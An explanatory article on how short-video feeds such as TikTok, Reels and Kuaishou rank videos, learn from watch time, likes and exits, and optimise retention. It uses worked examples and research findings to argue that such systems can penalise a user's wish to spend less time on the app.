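# How video feeds learn from user responses, and why a system that optimises watch time can absorb a wish to use it less

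## How a video feed chooses what to show and learns from each response

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for each user. On TikTok, YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and the Chinese app Kuaishou, the items are short videos that play one after another. The software chooses their order by predicting how the user will respond to each video it might show. It then records the actual response and uses it to make later predictions. Responses include watching, liking, sharing and returning to the app, which the industry collectively calls engagement.

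Suppose a user opens a video app at lunch and sees clip after clip of strangers arguing in car parks. She presses "not interested" on one of them and closes the app, annoyed at having lost half an hour. When she opens it again that evening, the feed is full of kitchen renovations instead of arguments, and she watches for an hour.

At lunch she wanted to see less of a topic and to spend less time on the app. Pressing "Not interested" communicates only the first wish. According to Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, the company's public description of how it ranks Reels, the system responds to the button by trying to filter out similar reels. The equivalent page for Instagram's discovery tab, Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, adds a tool for naming the types of content a user would like to see more or less of. Neither tool lets a user ask to spend less time on the app. On that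 reading, the evening feed gave her what she had asked for. Her wish to spend less time reached the system, if at all, only when she closed the app, and some systems treat leaving and later returning as outcomes to optimise in their own right.

Some users say that even asking to see less of a topic fails. They keep seeing a kind of video after skipping it or pressing the button, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) (the FYP, or For You page, is TikTok's main feed). Audits can test such complaints, but explaining how they could arise requires following a video through the system.

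### From billions of items to one score

A large platform holds billions of items, too many for an accurate ranking model to score in the moment before a screen loads. The system therefore narrows them in stages, starting with rough methods that need little computation and ending with a model that needs much more. On Instagram Explore, retrieval methods select thousands of candidates, a lightweight model narrows them down, and a heavy model scores the best 100 (Meta, 2023). Reels also narrows its candidates to about 100. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the company's published code backwards from the screen and found that X, where the items are posts of every sort, starts from about 1,700 candidates.

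To find a few thousand plausible items without scoring every item, Meta trains two neural networks together, one for facts about the user and one for facts about the item. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training adjusts both networks until a user's embedding is close to those of the items that the user engages with. The system then finds candidates by looking up the items whose embeddings are closest to the user's. An item's embedding does not depend on who is watching, so Meta can compute it ahead of time, once a day. Other candidates come from simpler sources, such as trending posts or items similar to ones the user has saved or shared. A system can also find candidates by comparing what different users have engaged with. In TikTok's example, if two users have engaged with the same two videos, the system may predict that one of them will also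 engage with a third video that the other has engaged with.

For each surviving candidate the heavy model predicts several responses at once. The Reels description lists, among many others, the chance that the user will watch for less than three seconds, comment, reshare, follow the author, or watch more of the reel than 95% of the people who watched reels of the same length. The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

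score(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(u, v)

Here u is the user, v the video, pₖ the predicted probability or amount of response k, and wₖ the weight the company gives that response. The public formulas all have this form. Meta's version gives positive weights to a click and a like, and subtracts the weighted probability that the user will ask to see less. *What Makes TikTok Tick* summarises a New York Times report on a leaked TikTok document, in which the score adds up the predictions for a like, a comment, a play and playing time, each multiplied by a value. The same document gives time spent and repeat use as the main factors behind daily use. In 2026, X still computes a weighted combination of predicted engagements, though a single model now makes the predictions.

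Some invented numbers show the formula at work. Each expected second of watching is worth one point.

| Predicted response | Weight | Kitchen video | Argument video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched | 1 | 18 | 27 |
| Like | 20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Share | 40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "Not interested" | −100 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| **Score** | | **19.8** | **22.0** |

The argument video goes first, although the user is six times as likely to press "not interested" on it, because its nine extra seconds of expected viewing outweigh the higher expected penalty. The order would flip if the company set the penalty above 144 instead of 100. It could also flip after the user presses "not interested" on a similar clip. The model might then put the chance of another press at 0.15, which would lower the argument video's score to 13 and put the kitchen video first. The press would change the order, but the feed would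 still rank videos by the same formula, and none of the terms these companies name represents a wish to spend less time on the feed.

Outsiders seldom see the weights that feeds actually use. X publishes much of its code, but Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 points at which the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release, and the parts that rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the code released in 2023, when X was still Twitter, notes a high weight on predicted negative feedback and adds that platforms change such weights often. Pressing the button might therefore have a large or small effect, depending on the current weight.

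After scoring the videos, a platform can still adjust which ones it shows. Meta removes or demotes some items on safety grounds and may apply rules such as not showing the same author twice in a row. TikTok (2023) describes a similar rule for creators and sounds, and says that it deliberately mixes in videos from outside a user's known interests. The app then fetches a batch of videos. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, saw TikTok's website load 5 to 11 at a time. As each video plays, the system logs what the user does. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, released a set of such logs from Kuaishou, with 12 kinds of response for each video, including likes, "hate" and viewing time.

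### Implicit and explicit signals

Some entries in such a log are explicit signals, which users send deliberately, for example by pressing "not interested". Far more are implicit signals, behaviour that the system treats as a preference whether or not the user meant to express one. TikTok's leaflet for users, *Control your scroll*, lists how long someone watched a video and whether they finished it alongside likes and follows. Meta counts stopping a recommended video after a few seconds as a sign that the user isn't interested. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that TikTok uses implicit signals from the start, which gives its users less explicit control than they have on services where they begin by choosing whom to follow.

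A video feed collects far more watch times than presses of buttons such as "Show More" and "Show Less". Meta has described how hard it was to train a model on its versions of these buttons, which someone might press once a month while liking or commenting every day. Nearly every video, by contrast, produces a watch time. The TikTok users whom Masood and colleagues studied saw an average of 332 videos a day, so one who pressed a button once a month would produce about 10,000 watch times for each press. Giving presses a heavy weight can partly compensate, and a press indicates a preference more clearly than any single watch time. But the model still has few examples from which to learn what a press predicts.

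Watch time has become the main feedback on short-video platforms because feeds now often start videos automatically. Gao and colleagues describe two main layouts on Kuaishou. In one, the user scrolls past two columns of thumbnails and taps a video to open it, so the tap shows a choice. In the other, which people use more, each video starts without a tap, so the platform has to rely on how long the user lets it run. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond a Scalar* that clicks carry little information in such a feed.

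What a given watch time means also depends on the video's length. In an example from the same paper, ten seconds is nearly all of a 12-second video but an early exit from a 60-second one. One of the predictions on Meta's list avoids this problem by comparing a user's viewing with other people's viewing of equally long reels. When the logged time exceeds the video's length, the public datasets that Liu and colleagues used don't show whether the user replayed the video deliberately or it looped automatically.

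### Two speeds of learning

The evening feed differed from the lunchtime feed, so something in the system had changed in between. A model makes a prediction by applying its parameters, the numbers set during training, to inputs that include the user's recorded history. The history can change within seconds, but the parameters change only through training.

When someone opens Explore, Meta fetches the latest data about that user and computes the user's embedding on the spot. Its prediction of whether a user will comment on a reel draws partly on which authors the user has commented on in the past hour. X's model reads the last 128 posts a user engaged with, according to Social Media Today, so a new like pushes the oldest post off the list. None of this involves training, and the scores change because the same model receives different inputs.

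Training is slower, though not always by much. Meta wrote in 2023 that it could retrain Explore's ranking models every hour, as soon as it had new data. Online learning means updating a model continuously from new responses instead of retraining it occasionally in large batches.

A toy model shows how one skip changes a feed's predictions quickly, through the user's history, and more slowly, through training. Let the chance that a user finishes a cooking video be σ(−1 + 2x), where x is the share of recent cooking videos that the user finished and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For a user who finished half of them, the prediction is 0.50. She skips the next one, and her share falls to 0.4. At the next request the prediction is 0.45, although the parameters are still −1 and 2. Training later uses the same skip. Because the model had predicted 0.50 and the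 outcome was 0, one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 changes the parameters to −1.05 and 1.975. Her prediction falls again, to about 0.44. The same parameters apply to every user, so the prediction for someone else whose share is still 0.5 also falls, from 0.50 to 0.48.

In a real system, one skip among billions of responses would hardly change the parameters that all users share. It would have more effect on parameters specific to that user or video, because few examples update them.

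### ByteDance's Monolith

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes an online learning system from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The paper's starting point is that a person's interests can change from one minute to the next, so a model begins to become outdated once its training stops.

The process begins with two streams of records, one of what users do, such as clicking or liking, and one of features, the facts about the user and item that go into a prediction. A program called a joiner matches the two using a key unique to each request. Each match becomes a training example that pairs the inputs with the response. Late responses complicate the matching, since someone may buy an item days after seeing it. The joiner therefore looks for the features first in a cache in memory and then in a larger store on disk, which holds older ones.

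Most videos shown get no positive response, so the system trains on only a sample of these negative examples to keep them from vastly outnumbering the positive ones. This sampling would make the model overestimate how often people respond positively, so the engineers correct its output when it makes a prediction. Suppose that 1% of showings get a like and the system keeps one negative example in ten. Likes then make up about 9% of the training data. Subtracting the natural logarithm of 10 from the model's log-odds brings a prediction of 9% back to 1%.

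The system trains on these examples continuously. A worker machine reads each one as it arrives and adjusts a training copy of the parameters, while a separate serving copy produces users' recommendations. The models usually take up several terabytes, which makes it hard to keep the serving copy up to date, so the system updates two kinds of parameter on different schedules. The embeddings of individual users and items change only when an example involves them, so about once a minute the system copies only those that have changed. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each have changed, that comes to roughly 400 megabytes a minute. The weights of the neural network, which all users share, change slowly, so the system copies them once a day, when traffic is lowest.

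Liu and colleagues tested how much faster updates improve predictions, using seven days of public advertising data. They trained a model on five days, then fed it the other two in slices and refreshed the serving copy after each slice. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click, here as a percentage. The model reached about 79.4 without updates, 79.66 with an update every five hours, 79.78 with one every hour, and 79.80 with one every half hour. Going from hourly to half-hourly updates thus added 0.02 points, and the experiment did not try intervals of a minute. A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models showed a far larger improvement, of 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days, but the paper gives no absolute scores that would explain the gap between the two results.

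The engineers were also surprised to find that losing some recent data hardly affected the model's quality, so they back up the training copy only once a day. In their worked example, one of a thousand machines fails every ten days, losing a day's feedback from 15,000 of 15 million users. Average quality across millions of users is therefore a poor guide to whether any one user's feed will respond to what they have just done.

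The paper names only one deployment, BytePlus Recommend, a recommendation product that ByteDance offers to other businesses. It lists short-video ranking among the uses that motivated the design, but it does not mention TikTok's feed or show how quickly TikTok's models update.

### Why a like may leave no trace in the next videos

Many TikTok users expect that if they like a video about dogs, the feed will immediately show them more dogs. Masood and colleagues tested that belief on viewing histories that 100 users downloaded from TikTok and donated. A video-analysis model turned each of about 2.65 million videos into a list of 100 numbers, so that the distance between two lists measures how much the videos differ in content. For example, two gaming clips were 28 units apart, while a concert clip was 57 or 58 units from each of them.

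Masood and colleagues found that the videos shown after a like lay further from the liked video than those shown before it. Across some 83,000 likes, the average difference was 4.6 units when they compared the ten videos on each side. It was 0.78 with 50 videos on each side and 0.35 with 100, and the results for some 40,000 shares were similar. If a like took effect at once, the later videos should be closer, so the researchers conclude that recommendations do not reflect the action just performed. They suggest that a run of similar videos may prompt the like, or that the system may treat a like as a peak of engagement and begin to explore.

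If people tend to like a dog video when they are deep in a run of dog videos, comparing the feed before and after the like is biased, because runs end. The feed might have moved away from dogs even faster without the like, and the comparison cannot show whether it would have. The data are still evidence against the stronger belief that a like visibly shifts the next ten or hundred videos towards its subject. The analysis covers only likes and shares, so it does not show what happens after a user presses "not interested". The data are also older than the present American app. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's US business, and it will lease ByteDance's algorithm and retrain it only on American users' data, as Jacobs reports in *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts a ban*.

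ByteDance can train a model by the minute even if a user's latest like has no visible effect on the feed. Monolith, the system that trains this often, is documented in a different product from TikTok. Even if TikTok trains as often, some of the next videos are already loaded in the app when the user likes one. If TikTok loads 5 to 11 at a time, it chose the next several before the like, which could explain much of the result over ten videos, but not over a hundred. The rules on variety are also designed to limit near-repeats.

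The like may also add little information. By the time someone likes a dog video, they have usually watched it, and often several others like it, and those watch times have already raised the predictions for dog videos. The like adds one entry to a long history and affects a sum with many terms. A model can also improve its AUC by learning from everybody's recent behaviour to order videos better in general, without any single action having an effect that the person who took it could notice.

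TikTok's feed does change over a day or more. Masood and colleagues sorted the videos into 100 groups by content and found that users spent about half of each day's viewing time on their top five groups, and that on average four of those five were new the next day. Changing moods, new uploads and the system's exploration could each produce that turnover. The user with the car-park arguments therefore could not tell whether pressing the button had worked just from seeing another argument straight afterwards, or from seeing none that evening.

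### Two forms of feedback loop

However quickly the system updates, each response affects later predictions, and those predictions determine what the user can respond to next. This cycle is called a feedback loop. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), biases build up as the cycle repeats, so popular items become more dominant while obscure ones stay obscure.

The loop can distort the data even when the user's tastes stay the same. Users can respond only to the items a system recommends, as *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, so the training data over-represent whatever earlier models favoured. Suppose a user would finish half of all cooking videos and half of all travel videos. By chance, she finishes three of her first five cooking videos and one of her first five travel videos. A system that always shows the topic with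 the higher rate now shows cooking. After 95 more cooking videos, its estimate for cooking has almost certainly settled near 0.5. Its estimate for travel is still 0.2, because it has shown no more travel videos that could correct it. Someone reading the log would conclude that she prefers cooking, though she likes both equally. Researchers call this exposure bias, and it leads later generations of a model to recommend items similar to those recommended before, as *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) explains.

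The loop can also change the user. After watching a hundred cooking videos, she may like cooking more than she did before. This is called a preference shift, a change in what someone wants caused by what the system showed them. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, model a system that is designed as if users' tastes were fixed, even though its recommendations change them.

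Both forms appear in an ordinary log as a growing share of cooking videos, but they respond differently when the system changes what it shows. For two weeks in 2022, Kuaishou occasionally replaced a recommendation with a random video without telling its users, and Gao and colleagues published the responses of 27,285 people to 1.19 million of these insertions. Random videos can correct the skewed data, because a user who still likes travel videos will watch one when it appears. They do not reverse a preference shift. A user who has come to prefer cooking will skip the travel video, and the system will correctly record that she did not want it.

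## What the system learns when someone closes the app

Closing the app ends the session, which is a single visit from opening the app to leaving it. It is therefore a response to the whole feed, while a skip is evidence about one video. When the lunchtime user left in annoyance, the system lost the time she would have spent watching the videos that came next.

### How much an exit costs

A simple model gives the size of that loss. Suppose that each video holds the user for w seconds on average, and that after each one she continues with probability s. She then watches 1/(1 − s) videos on average, which gives

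expected viewing = w / (1 − s)

If w is 15 seconds and s is 0.95, she watches 20 videos on average, or 300 seconds. Raising s to 0.97 increases this to 500 seconds. Raising w by a third instead, to 20 seconds, increases it only to 400. To reach 500 seconds without changing s, w would have to be 25 seconds.

The same arithmetic can change which video the system shows first. In the earlier scoring example, the argument video had 27 expected seconds of viewing and the kitchen video 18. Suppose the user leaves after an argument video 10% of the time and after a kitchen video 5% of the time, and that whenever she stays she watches for another 300 seconds. The argument video is then worth 27 + 0.90 × 300 = 297 seconds, and the kitchen video 18 + 0.95 × 300 = 303. A system that counts only the current video's seconds would show the argument video first, while one that also counts later viewing would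 show the kitchen video. The second system could therefore have filled her evening feed with renovations even if she had never pressed "not interested", because people like her leave more often after argument videos.

Formal models of recommendation have often left out the possibility that users will leave. Many treat the system as a gambler choosing repeatedly among slot machines, where each choice affects the payoff of a round but not the number of rounds. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) changed the model so that dissatisfied users may leave and never come back. Recommendations then affect both the payoff of each round and the number of rounds.

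A single exit is weak evidence that a video made someone leave, because people also close apps when their bus arrives or the picture freezes. In the streaming data behind *Towards User-level QoE* (2025), playback stalls were the main factor in whether viewers left. A system can learn which videos make people leave only by averaging over many exits.

The formula also doesn't show whether recommendations can change s by much. In *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) had 30 university students use a test app with 1,000 short videos for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. On two days the app suggested videos from the same category as the one playing, and on the other two it drew evenly from five categories. Median viewing per session was 1,078.5 seconds with similar videos and 700.2 with mixed ones. The students left the app after 2.5% of videos in one condition and 3.0% in the other, which Kim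 and Lee call comparable. With similar videos, viewing per video was nearly a third higher (44.8 seconds, up from 34.0), but the number of videos per session was only slightly higher (25, up from 23). Most of the extra viewing in this small experiment therefore seems to have come from a higher w.

### Exit prediction on Kuaishou

Kuaishou sends videos to the app in lists of six. After the ranking models narrow the candidates to about 120, a program called the generator assembles several possible lists, and another called the evaluator picks one. Engineers call this step re-ranking.

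Earlier evaluators valued a list as though the user would watch all of it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generation to Consumption*, describe an evaluator named CAVE that allows for her leaving partway through:

value of a list = Σⱼ pⱼ · rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the predicted value of the first j videos taken together, and pⱼ is the predicted probability that the user exits after video j.

In an invented example, list A has three videos that offer 10, 10 and 40 seconds of viewing, and list B has three that offer 20, 18 and 12. List A has the larger total, 60 seconds against 50. But if the user has a 50% chance of leaving after the first video, 30% after the second and 20% after the third, list A's expected viewing time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 23 seconds, and list B's is 31.4. If list A interested the user more, so that the chance of leaving was only 10% after each of its first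 two videos, its expected viewing time would rise to 51 seconds, more than list B's. The formula favours lists that put their best videos early and lists that people are unlikely to abandon.

CAVE builds its exit probabilities from two parts. A neural network predicts interest-driven exits from the user's features and the videos so far. The system models random exits, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to outside factors such as fatigue or distraction, by fitting a Weibull distribution to the exits of all users together. Statisticians use this curve for the time until an event. On data from 100,000 Kuaishou users, the full model ranked a user's lists correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 72% without the random part and 66% without the interest-driven part.

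If someone allows herself half an hour and keeps to it, the model doesn't represent her decision to stop. It can treat her exit only as a loss of interest, which better videos might have prevented, or as noise, which no video would have changed.

In a live test of at least two weeks, with tens of millions of users in each group, CAVE raised average viewing per video by 0.068% and LT7, a seven-day measure of retention (the share of users who come back within a set period), by 0.065%. Kuaishou then deployed CAVE to all its users.

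Its proposed successor comes closer to the calculation with w and s. *SWIM* (Pu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) predicts for each video the probability that the user will continue past it, given what she has already watched in the session. Multiplying these probabilities gives her chance of reaching each later position, which the system uses to weight the expected reward there. Pu and colleagues replaced CAVE with this evaluator for 5% of traffic on Kuaishou's main feed, where users spend more than two hours a day on average. Over seven days, time in the app rose by 0.351% and LT7 by 0.048%.

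However, both CAVE and the new evaluator choose a list by adding up rewards only within that list, which weakens the incentive to prevent exits. Over six videos of 15 seconds each, with s at 0.95, expected viewing is about 79 seconds. Raising s to 0.97 adds only 4 seconds, while raising w from 15 to 20 seconds adds 26. In this example, the increase in s adds more viewing time than the increase in w only if the system counts at least 39 videos ahead. CAVE and its successor show that Kuaishou predicts exits and uses the predictions, but their formulas don't count viewing after the sixth video.

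Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions by the total reward that follows them, including rewards that arrive much later. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed and Singh, 2025) used it to optimise whole sessions on a video streaming platform. Compared with a conventional system trained on immediate responses, this increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%, and the depth of sessions with at least ten interactions by 4.71%.

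### Optimising the time until the next visit

Kuaishou had already extended optimisation beyond the single session. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes its method, RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention). The main target is returning time, the gap between the end of one session and the start of the next.

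Each time the app requests more videos, RLUR receives a description of the situation, called the state. The state contains the user's age, gender and location, statistics on her past behaviour, her responses to the videos in the previous three requests, the context of the request, and features of the candidate videos. It doesn't include why she last left or how often she wants to come back.

RLUR's action is then to set the eight ranking weights wₖ in the scoring formula, each between 0 and 4. The weights apply to the predictions for watch time, a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment and a visit to the creator's page. RLUR can now change them for each user and each request. The user receives the six videos with the highest scores.

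Her responses produce an immediate reward, which is the number of seconds she watches plus the number of times she likes, follows, comments or shares. A like thus adds as much as one second of viewing. After she leaves and comes back, the system also learns the returning time. RLUR tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where Tᵢ is the returning time after session i. The discount factor γ makes later gaps count for less, and Cai and colleagues found that 0.95 worked best. Within a session they apply no discount, because otherwise the returning time would hardly affect the choices made early in a long visit.

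Two networks called critics estimate the results of an action. One predicts the discounted sum of returning times, and the other predicts the immediate rewards plus a bonus for situations the system has rarely encountered. The policy, the network that sets the weights, learns to lower the first estimate and raise the second, treating both goals as equally important. RLUR is therefore still trained to increase watch time. Cai and colleagues justify this by noting that immediate responses are correlated with quick returns, and that a reward arriving hours or days later gives the system little to learn from by itself.

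The first test of the method used a simulator built from the Kuaishou data with randomly inserted videos. Under the Cross Entropy Method, a standard way of searching for good ranking weights by trial, the average time before a simulated user returned was 2.036 days. A stripped-down RLUR that considered only the next gap reduced this to 2.001 days, and one that also considered later gaps reduced it to 1.961, so looking several sessions ahead helped, at least with simulated users. The full system reduced it to 1.892 days.

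In the live test, Cai and colleagues compared RLUR with a baseline, the Cross Entropy Method, on randomly divided users for more than 100 days. App openings settled at 0.450% above the baseline and daily users at 0.2% above it. Retention rose by 0.053% for the next day and by 0.063% for the seventh. The gains in retention and daily users exceed the thresholds that Cai and colleagues give for statistical significance on short-video platforms (0.01% and 0.1%), but they report no confidence intervals. The effect on any one person is small, since someone who opens the app five times a day would open it about eight more times a year. RLUR also differs from the baseline in many other ways, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from targeting returning time. The live results include no measure of whether users were glad to return more often.

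Suppose a user wants to use the app less and succeeds, opening it every 24 hours instead of every 8. Ignoring session length, her discounted sum of returning times rises from 8/(1 − 0.95) = 160 hours to 24/(1 − 0.95) = 480 hours. RLUR is designed to minimise this sum, so her success counts as a worse result. In training, the ranking weights that preceded her longer absences will score worse than weights that preceded quick returns by users in similar states.

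RLUR softens this penalty. Returning times vary for many reasons outside the app, so Cai and colleagues reduce the noise by dividing each actual gap by a predicted one, and cap the result at 3. A model estimates the probability that the user will stay away longer than a threshold that 60% of gaps fall below, and the system multiplies that probability by the threshold to get the predicted gap. If the threshold is 20 hours and the user visits every 8 hours, the model might estimate a 40% chance that she will stay away longer than 20 hours, for a predicted gap of 8 hours. Once the model has adjusted to her new habit, it might estimate a 90% chance, for a predicted gap of 18 hours.

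| | Every 8 hours | Every 24 hours, old prediction | Every 24 hours, new prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual gap (hours) | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Predicted gap (hours) | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| Ratio | 1 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Discounted sum of ratios | 20 | 60 | 26.7 |

The penalty still triples at first, but after the prediction adjusts, it is a third higher than before she cut back. It cannot disappear, because the predicted gap can never exceed the 20-hour threshold and her actual gap is 24 hours. The penalty is also capped. With a predicted gap of 18 hours, any absence longer than 54 hours receives the same penalty as one of exactly 54. The penalty does not apply to someone who quits for good, because the system records the returning time only when the user opens the app again.

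Kuaishou still uses retention as a main measure of success. *ConAlign* (2026), which describes another change to its video ranking, treats LT7 as the core retention metric and reports a 0.069% rise in daily users. The company can also bring users back sooner without changing the feed. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a system that chooses what to send in push notifications and reports that it raised daily users by 0.181% and time in the app by 0.148%. Pinterest, where people browse and save images and videos, also tries to bring users back. It trained a ranking model to predict whether they would revisit content. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a 0.08% rise in active users in a two-month test of the model with about 12 million users in each group.

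### Longer sessions and faster returns

If longer sessions made people return sooner, a system that aimed to shorten the time between visits would have a reason to prolong sessions even if it gave watch time no direct weight. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) compared the median time until the next visit after longer and shorter Pinterest sessions, using nine cutoffs from 2 to 38 minutes. At every cutoff, the median time was shorter after the longer sessions. The difference was about 2.2 hours with a 5-minute cutoff and about 2.7 hours with a 20-minute cutoff.

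Wang and colleagues describe this result as observational rather than causal, and it could arise even if session length had no effect on when people return. Suppose one person visits for half an hour every 4 hours and another for 3 minutes once a day, and neither person's next visit depends on how long the last one ran. Their pooled sessions would still show long visits followed by quick returns, because the heavier user supplies all the long ones. Free time could produce the same pattern within one person's record, since a day off allows both longer and more frequent visits.

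Even a causal link would not show that people valued the longer sessions. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) applies a model from economics in which heavy past use increases the benefit of using more now. Under that model, a long session would bring someone back quickly whether or not she thought the time was well spent.

In experiments at Pinterest, Wang and colleagues changed the home feed's ranking to favour posts that tend to lead to further actions later in the session, such as downloads and screenshots. This raised total time in the app by 0.10% and the number of weekly users by 0.1%. The results do not show that spending more time in the app made people return more, because posts that suit people better could have increased each separately. Pinterest also differs from apps that play one short video after another, since many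 people use it to collect ideas for something they plan to do.

### The case for retention as a measure of satisfaction

Engineers who optimise retention often present it as a correction to watch time. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, a later Kuaishou project, treat a user's return as an overall estimate of her satisfaction at the end of the session. They argue that a system optimised for clicks may keep recommending addictive content, which appeals at first but soon loses its charm. Optimising for return visits as well would discourage such recommendations. *SaFRO* (2026), on Kuaishou's search results, likewise takes a 60-day rise in retention as evidence of long-term satisfaction, and some academic work uses the probability of return in a similar way.

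The argument has some experimental support. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when someone opens a recommendation, finds she doesn't want it and carries on for a while anyway. In a survey of users recruited mainly through a Chinese site for software developers, 59% said such experiences left them frustrated or feeling they had wasted their time, and 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform that kept producing them.

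Zou and colleagues then changed the training data on a Chinese video platform. Every click had previously counted as a positive example, but now a click counted as negative if the user watched a smaller share of the video than she usually did. In two week-long tests with 80,000 users each, next-day return rose by 0.67% and 0.36%, while time on the platform fell by 1.18% and 1.28%. A company that judged the two versions by next-day return rather than watch time would therefore have chosen the new one.

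The evidence is thin, however. The daily changes in next-day return ranged from −0.69% to +1.92%, so the seven-day average is uncertain, and users were not asked whether they were more satisfied. Removing unwanted items also does not always reduce use. When Wang and colleagues taught Pinterest's ranking model to avoid posts that people open and abandon almost at once, total time in the app rose by 0.35%. RLUR is designed to increase both retention and viewing. In the live tests of CAVE and its successor, the two rose together, so those results cannot show which one Kuaishou would give up if they conflicted.

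The defence also depends on regret keeping people away. If a user dislikes a session and stays away for two days because of it, RLUR's returning time captures the effect. But Zou and colleagues point out that people may also return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no good alternative. The lunchtime user was annoyed at losing half an hour and still came back the same evening. If she normally returns after a day, the session she regretted looks better than average by this measure. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) surveys mathematical models in which viewers leave a platform and others in which they stay longer than they intended.

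Returning time is misleading in the opposite way when a user stays away by choice. Someone may enjoy every session and still want to leave 24 hours between visits. RLUR has no target gap at which it stops optimising for an earlier return, and the returning-time part of its objective can improve only if she opens the app sooner than she meant to.

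## Why longer viewing does not show that people want to watch more

Many people open these apps more often, and stay longer, than they intend. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song asked about 2,000 American adults how they felt about their recent smartphone use, and more than half said they used their phones too much. The same economists' later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), reports that about 40% would ideally have cut their use by more than a fifth, while about 42% wanted no change. Software designers have responded with hundreds of tools for limiting screen time. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites a review of 367 of them.

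### Paying people to cut back, and letting them set limits

People can say they want to use their phones less without acting on it, so Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment to see what they would do. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads that gave no hint of the subject, and 1,938 people completed the 12-week study in the spring and summer of 2020. Each installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok.

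For three weeks, a randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use of these apps, up to $150. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the first three weeks and 12 minutes less in the next three. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that current use increases later demand.

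A separate random draw gave 60% of the participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, and most users could not immediately lift them when the time ran out. Nobody paid participants to use the tool, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who always stopped when she planned to would have no reason to pay for it. The participants' willingness to pay suggests that they expect to use the apps more than they now think best, which economists call a self-control problem.

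People in experiments sometimes accept such restrictions carelessly or to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept setting limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used them most also tended to show other signs of wanting to cut back. When comparing the bonus with a fixed payment, 24% of participants said they valued the bonus more because it would give them a reason to use their phones less.

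The study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This figure comes from a model in which a person plans as if x minutes of use were worth u(x), but at the moment of choice acts as if they were worth u(x) + γx, where γ is the strength of the temptation. Removing temptation first cuts use by 22 minutes a day, the same amount as the limits did. Lower use then weakens the habit, which lowers use further. In a simplified version of this feedback, each minute cut leads to a further cut of 0.54 minutes, and so on, for a total of 22/(1 − 0.54), or about 48 minutes.

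The 22 minutes is a measured effect, while the 48 minutes also depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. Participants also differed widely from the average. The model attributes less than 10 minutes a day to self-control problems for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They were volunteers at the start of the pandemic, before short-video feeds had spread to most of these apps. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. However, the share due to self-control problems rose when the economists reweighted the sample to resemble American adults more closely.

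People can overuse the apps and still be better off with them. In the policy brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, but cite estimates that a single platform gives its users benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

### Later evidence from short video

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) partly challenges these findings. The researchers paid users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, either to switch off personalisation or to stop using the app for four weeks. Those who stopped did not use Douyin significantly less afterwards, and their mental health was worse than the control group's. This conflicts with the lasting effect of the American bonus and suggests that a break does not always weaken the habit. Those who only switched off personalisation did use the app less afterwards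 and reported working or studying more efficiently. The experiment did not test whether people would choose to limit themselves, so it does not contradict the evidence from the time limits.

Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, inferred how long people planned to watch from their purchases. An American app sold a drama in 80 one-minute episodes, which viewers unlocked with tokens. Larger packages of tokens cost less per episode, so a viewer who expected to watch the whole series would save money by buying a large one. Buying a small package suggests that the viewer planned to watch only a few episodes. By this measure, paying viewers planned to watch for 28 minutes and watched for 51, or 82% longer.

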